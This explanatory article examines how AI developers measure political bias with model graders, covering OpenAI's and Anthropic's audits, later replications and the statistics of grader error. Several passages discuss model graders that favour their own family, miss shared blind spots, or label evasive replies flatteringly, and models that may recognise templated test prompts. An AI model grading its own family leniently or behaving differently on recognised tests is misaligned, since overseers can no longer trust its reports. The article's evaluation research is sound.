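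The grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. In Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI's researchers acknowledge room for improvement.

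The scale measures how biased an answer is but not in which direction. A model that amplified its users' politics could get the same score as one that always leaned left.

Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity did not score zero, so the size of a percentage improvement depends on which score counts as perfect. Suppose an older model scores 0.10, a newer one 0.07 and the reference answers 0.04 (invented numbers). The newer model's score is 30% lower than the older one's, but its excess over the reference answers is 50% lower, at 0.03 instead of 0.06. OpenAI used the reference answers to check the grader while refining the grader's instructions, but it does not report how often the grader agreed with human raters.

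OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. It attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. If one reply in 200 concerned politics (an invented share), 0.01% of all replies would be 2% of the political ones. OpenAI doesn't say what score counts as a sign of bias, but the threshold must be above zero, or its own reference answers would count as biased.

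### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health care policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, a measure Anthropic calls even-handedness. A model would score low if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

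| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its company's standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The grader scored two competitors slightly higher than both Claude models, which is evidence against strong favouritism. But the comparison with GPT-5 isn't quite fair, because Claude's standing instructions call for the behaviour the test measures, and Anthropic has found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Anthropic has also trained Claude on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. It therefore trained both the Claude models being tested and the grader on its own idea of fairness, and it also wrote the test.

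The grader also judged that Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

Anthropic then repeated part of the grading with other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92%. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise, so Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than humans.

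Agreement of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass. The six even-handedness scores average 89.5%. Two graders that each passed 89.5% of pairs at random would agree 0.895² + 0.105² = 81.2% of the time. On that assumption, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.920 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.57

which is only moderate agreement. Anthropic doesn't report how often the human graders agreed with Claude, which would say more about whether Claude was right.

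The graders' overall scores for the models also correlated. The correlation between Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's scores was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.86 figure is about 0.16 to 0.98. Llama 4 scored so far below the others that it could account for most of the correlation.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed on a sample of 250 prompts. The largest gap was for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which only one answer remarked that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Some of the difference may be technical, because Anthropic could read the probabilities behind Claude's verdicts but not those behind GPT-5's, so it could not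 set the same threshold for both. Claude seems to have been the stricter grader in these cases, but this doesn't show that it was equally strict with every model.

### How criteria and pairs help, and what they miss

A model asked "is this answer biased?" has to supply its own idea of the centre. Written criteria replace that question with narrower ones, such as whether both essays cite evidence, and other people can read the criteria and dispute them. Pairing the prompts helps further, because the grader compares two answers instead of placing one on a scale. Let q_L and q_R be the quality of the left-wing and right-wing essays as outside readers see it, and e_L and e_R the grader's errors. Then

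measured gap = (q_L + e_L) − (q_R + e_R) = (q_L − q_R) + (e_L − e_R)

An error that affects both essays equally doesn't change the gap between their scores. If outside readers give the essays 8 and 6, a grader that overrates everything by one point gives them 9 and 7 and still finds a gap of 2. But suppose the model left out the best conservative argument because its training seldom presented that argument well. A grader from the same family may also miss the omission. If it gives both essays 8, it finds no gap.

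Pairs of one-sided requests also can't show how a model leans when nobody asks it to take a side. With Claude as the grader, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, while Americans shown default answers that summer rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results can be right, since a model may argue equally well for either side on request and still lean left by default.

In May 2026, Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's published test on newer models and found another gap. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 90%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%. On the researchers' own test of framing, which compares answers about matched subjects such as Obama and Reagan, the same models scored between 38% and 41%. The two scales aren't equivalent, but models that help both sides can evidently still describe them differently. In one pair of answers, GPT-5.5 attributed harms to Christianity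 and its institutions, but in the answer about Islam it attributed them to extremist movements and particular interpretations.

Improving one measure can make another worse. When Phan and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score on the same prompts fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. An audit that measured only framing would have shown a clear improvement.

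Scores also depend on how the prompts are worded. Opus 4.7's helpfulness score was 89.6% when prompts began "Argue that" and 38.9% when they began "Tell me how". Anthropic's audit includes requests to argue a case, so its results may be weak evidence about more open questions.

Models may also recognise test prompts built from templates. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) had three people and three models rank real, templated and model-written prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. The people ranked a templated prompt first about 25% of the time, and the models only about 16%. For the same model and topic, templated and model-written prompts gave different estimates of political stance. Neutral templated prompts exaggerated the model's lean in the direction of the inserted phrase. Chalkidis did not test whether models answer differently because they recognise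 a template.

Some behaviour can be measured without judging tone. In an April 2026 election update, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 questions about the US midterms. A developer can count searches in its records, but the count shows only whether the model looked for current information, not whether it summarised that information fairly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar step, which brings voting information compiled with election officials into ChatGPT.

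### Claude's labels for Claude's values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Claude to study a week of real conversations on Anthropic's website in February 2025. From 700,000 conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku selected 308,210 that required subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values the assistant expressed in each. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the value might be "personal agency". Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written the replies in 91% of the original sample.

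The result was a list of 3,307 values, of which the most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because it was trained to be helpful. They add that Claude may understand the principles behind its replies better than another model would. The instructions may also have raised the count for helpfulness, since they told the grader to look for places where the assistant endorsed the user's values and helped the user achieve them.

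Six people checked Claude's labels on 80 conversations and accepted them for 79 (98.8%). The reviewers saw the labels and Claude's reasoning and judged whether they covered the values the reviewers would have named. This standard is easier to meet than matching labels that the reviewers had chosen independently. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The conversations also came from users who had submitted them as feedback and who may not be typical.

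One of the published examples shows how a label can be defensible and still flattering. A user wanted proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and an assistant twice declined to take a position. Claude labelled the reply as showing epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. The user might have called it evasive. A reviewer could reasonably accept all four labels without asking whether a less favourable one was missing.

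A good reason to use Claude here was that no employee had to read private conversations. Privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat any audit of live traffic, including OpenAI's.

### Hall's objection and the developers' reply

Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the study of how Americans perceive slant, objects to such audits in *AI's Political Architecture*. He calls the two companies' studies serious and thoughtful, and accepts that model graders make them easy to scale and repeat. But Hall argues that a model may be unable to detect political biases it acquired in training, much as partisans rarely consider themselves biased. He and his colleagues also found that models' ratings of slant frequently differ from the public's. Hall adds that the public is unlikely to trust a company that marks its own work: "We don't let students grade their own exams". Hall, who discloses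 paid advisory work for Meta on unrelated matters, wants companies to add ratings by users and independent organisations.

Anthropic anticipated part of this concern. It argues that its results did not depend strongly on the grader, because Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 gave broadly similar scores, though it accepts that other graders might give different ones.

Phan and colleagues' data allow a more direct check. Four models graded the framing of one another's answers and their own, as well as answers by three models from other companies (Qwen3-14B, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4.3). The published scores give these results, in percentage points, where self-preference is again the first difference minus the second:

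| Grader | Score for its own answers | Other graders' score for them | Difference | Difference for outside models | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 34.3 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.8 | 36.5 | +8.3 | +5.2 | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.8 | 33.1 | −3.3 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.9 | 40.6 | −2.7 | −1.7 | −1.0 |

Claude scored every model generously, including itself. The effects that remain after accounting for this are small, and with only three outside models they may be partly chance. On helpfulness, all four graders, including Claude, put Claude last among the frontier models. Developers can therefore fairly answer the charge of gross favouritism in audits of this kind. Favouritism can be much larger on other tasks, such as the medical rankings that Ansari and colleagues studied.

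The reply doesn't address Hall's other points. Replacing Claude with GPT-5 as the grader can't show whether the public would see the same slant, and it gives a sceptical public little reason to trust a test the developer designed and ran.

### Why agreement can't expose a shared error

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are slanted. Two graders each flag 8 of them and never flag a balanced answer. If their misses are independent, they will both flag only about 3.2 of the 20 (0.4 × 0.4 × 20), and they will disagree about 9.6 answers. A researcher can use that disagreement to estimate how many slanted answers there are in total:

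total ≈ (flagged by A × flagged by B) / flagged by both = 8 × 8 / 3.2 = 20

Now suppose both graders miss the same 12 answers because neither model detects a certain kind of omission. They flag the same 8 and agree on all 100 answers. The formula gives 8 × 8 / 8 = 8, so the estimate excludes the 12 missed answers. The graders are no more accurate than before, but their agreement has risen from about 90% to 100%. Adding a third grader with the same blind spot would change neither the estimate nor the agreement.

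Graders from different companies may well make the same errors, because they are trained on much of the same text and with similar post-training. The three graders in PoliticsBench agreed closely, yet they placed a balanced control text to the left of centre. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of graders' preference for their own model family, cites evidence that graders also favour models that behave like them, regardless of developer. Researchers can detect a shared error only by comparing the graders' verdicts with something other than models' verdicts.

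### Estimating how much a grader misses

Human labels on a sample of answers make it possible to correct a grader's results. The grader's sensitivity is the share of slanted answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of balanced answers that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that a grader flags both real cases and false alarms:

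observed rate = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders. In the following invented example, two developers' models are equally slanted, but the grader misses more slant in its own family's text:

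| | Another developer's answers | The grader's own family |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence of slant | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Observed rate | 20% | 14% |
| Corrected, using each family's own sensitivity | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected, using 80% for both | 20% | 12% |

For the grader's own family, the observed rate is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 14%. Correcting this with the grader's sensitivity on its own family gives (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 20%. If the developer measured sensitivity only on the other company's answers, it would divide by 0.75 and get 12%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 14%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a correction across models assumes the grader errs equally on all of them, and a grader that favours its own family does not meet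 that assumption.

The observed rate of slanted answers is 30% lower for the grader's own family than for the other, although the answers themselves don't differ. OpenAI also reported an improvement of about 30% when GPT-5 thinking compared itself and a close relative with older models. OpenAI reported average severity rather than the share of slanted answers, and there is no evidence that unequal sensitivity caused the improvement, but the published results can't rule it out.

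The correction is also unstable when the grader is weak. With a sensitivity of 15% and a specificity of 95%, the correction divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the estimate by ten points.

Very low rates are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's figure of under 0.01% implies that the grader's specificity on live traffic was at least about 99.99%, since otherwise false alarms alone would have exceeded the figure. It implies nothing about sensitivity. If the observed rate were exactly 0.01%, and every flagged reply really was slanted, the true prevalence would depend on sensitivity as follows:

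| Sensitivity | True prevalence |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0125% |
| 20% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 1% |

But if the specificity were exactly 99.99%, false alarms could account for every flagged reply, and the true prevalence could be zero. A low flag rate could mean either that the replies contain little slant or that the grader fails to detect it.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real case of this problem, in which a model checked the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions. The grader caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect present. At that sensitivity, a flag rate of 10% would imply a true defect rate of 29% to 56%, although the paper presents this range only as a rough illustration. The grader flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result.

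Measuring sensitivity at such low rates requires labeling a very large number of replies. If 0.01% of replies were slanted, a random sample of 30,000 would contain about three slanted ones, far too few to estimate what share the grader detects. A developer would do better to sample only political conversations and have people label those.

### What each remedy corrects

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
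|---|---|---|
| Graders from other developers | Favouritism towards the grader's own family | Opinions and blind spots that models share |
| People from both political sides | Errors that models share, and some of the public's distrust | Disagreement between people, and slant visible only across many answers |
| Hidden authorship | The effect of names and labels | Recognisable style and shared opinions |
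| Counterfactual tests, which change one detail and compare the answers | Errors that affect both answers equally | Slant that is the same in both answers |

*Poli-Bias* uses prompts that describe an invented violation of international law by one country against another, then swaps the two countries. The researchers tested seven models, none of them from Anthropic, so that Claude Opus 4.5 could grade the answers without judging its own family. A second grader, GLM-4.7, scored every pair again, and two people labelled 50 pairs without seeing either grader's scores. These labellers weren't assigned political sides, so their labels can't show whether supporters of the two countries would have agreed.

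The two graders agreed much more on how the models ranked than on how biased they were. Their rankings correlated at 0.93, but GLM-4.7's average scores for the models were 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude's on a scale from 0 to 15. A second grader's results are therefore better evidence for a model's place in a table than for a developer's claim that the model's absolute level of bias is low.

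Hiding the country names tested whether the grader favored some countries over others. Claude's scores with the names hidden agreed with its original scores at 0.97, compared with 0.99 when it regraded the same answers, so it seems to have reacted mainly to what the answers said. This kind of masking doesn't hide which model wrote the answers, though.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the audit needed controls to separate political bias from ordinary inconsistency. The answers differed considerably even when the researchers reworded only the opening sentence of a prompt. Swapping countries in conflict or political tension added another 1.24 points to the difference, compared with 0.57 for fictional countries and pairs with no recent conflict.

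Of these remedies, only human labels can reveal an error shared by all the models, but they are too expensive to collect for every answer. They are most useful on answers that the grader passed, because any slant it missed will be there. In the invented example above, the grader passes 86% of its own family's answers. Slanted answers that it missed make up 10% of the family's total, so they account for 0.10 / 0.86 = 11.6% of those that passed. For the other developer, the figure is 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%. If people read 200 passed answers from each family without knowing the source, they should find about 23 slanted ones from the grader's own family and 10 from the other.
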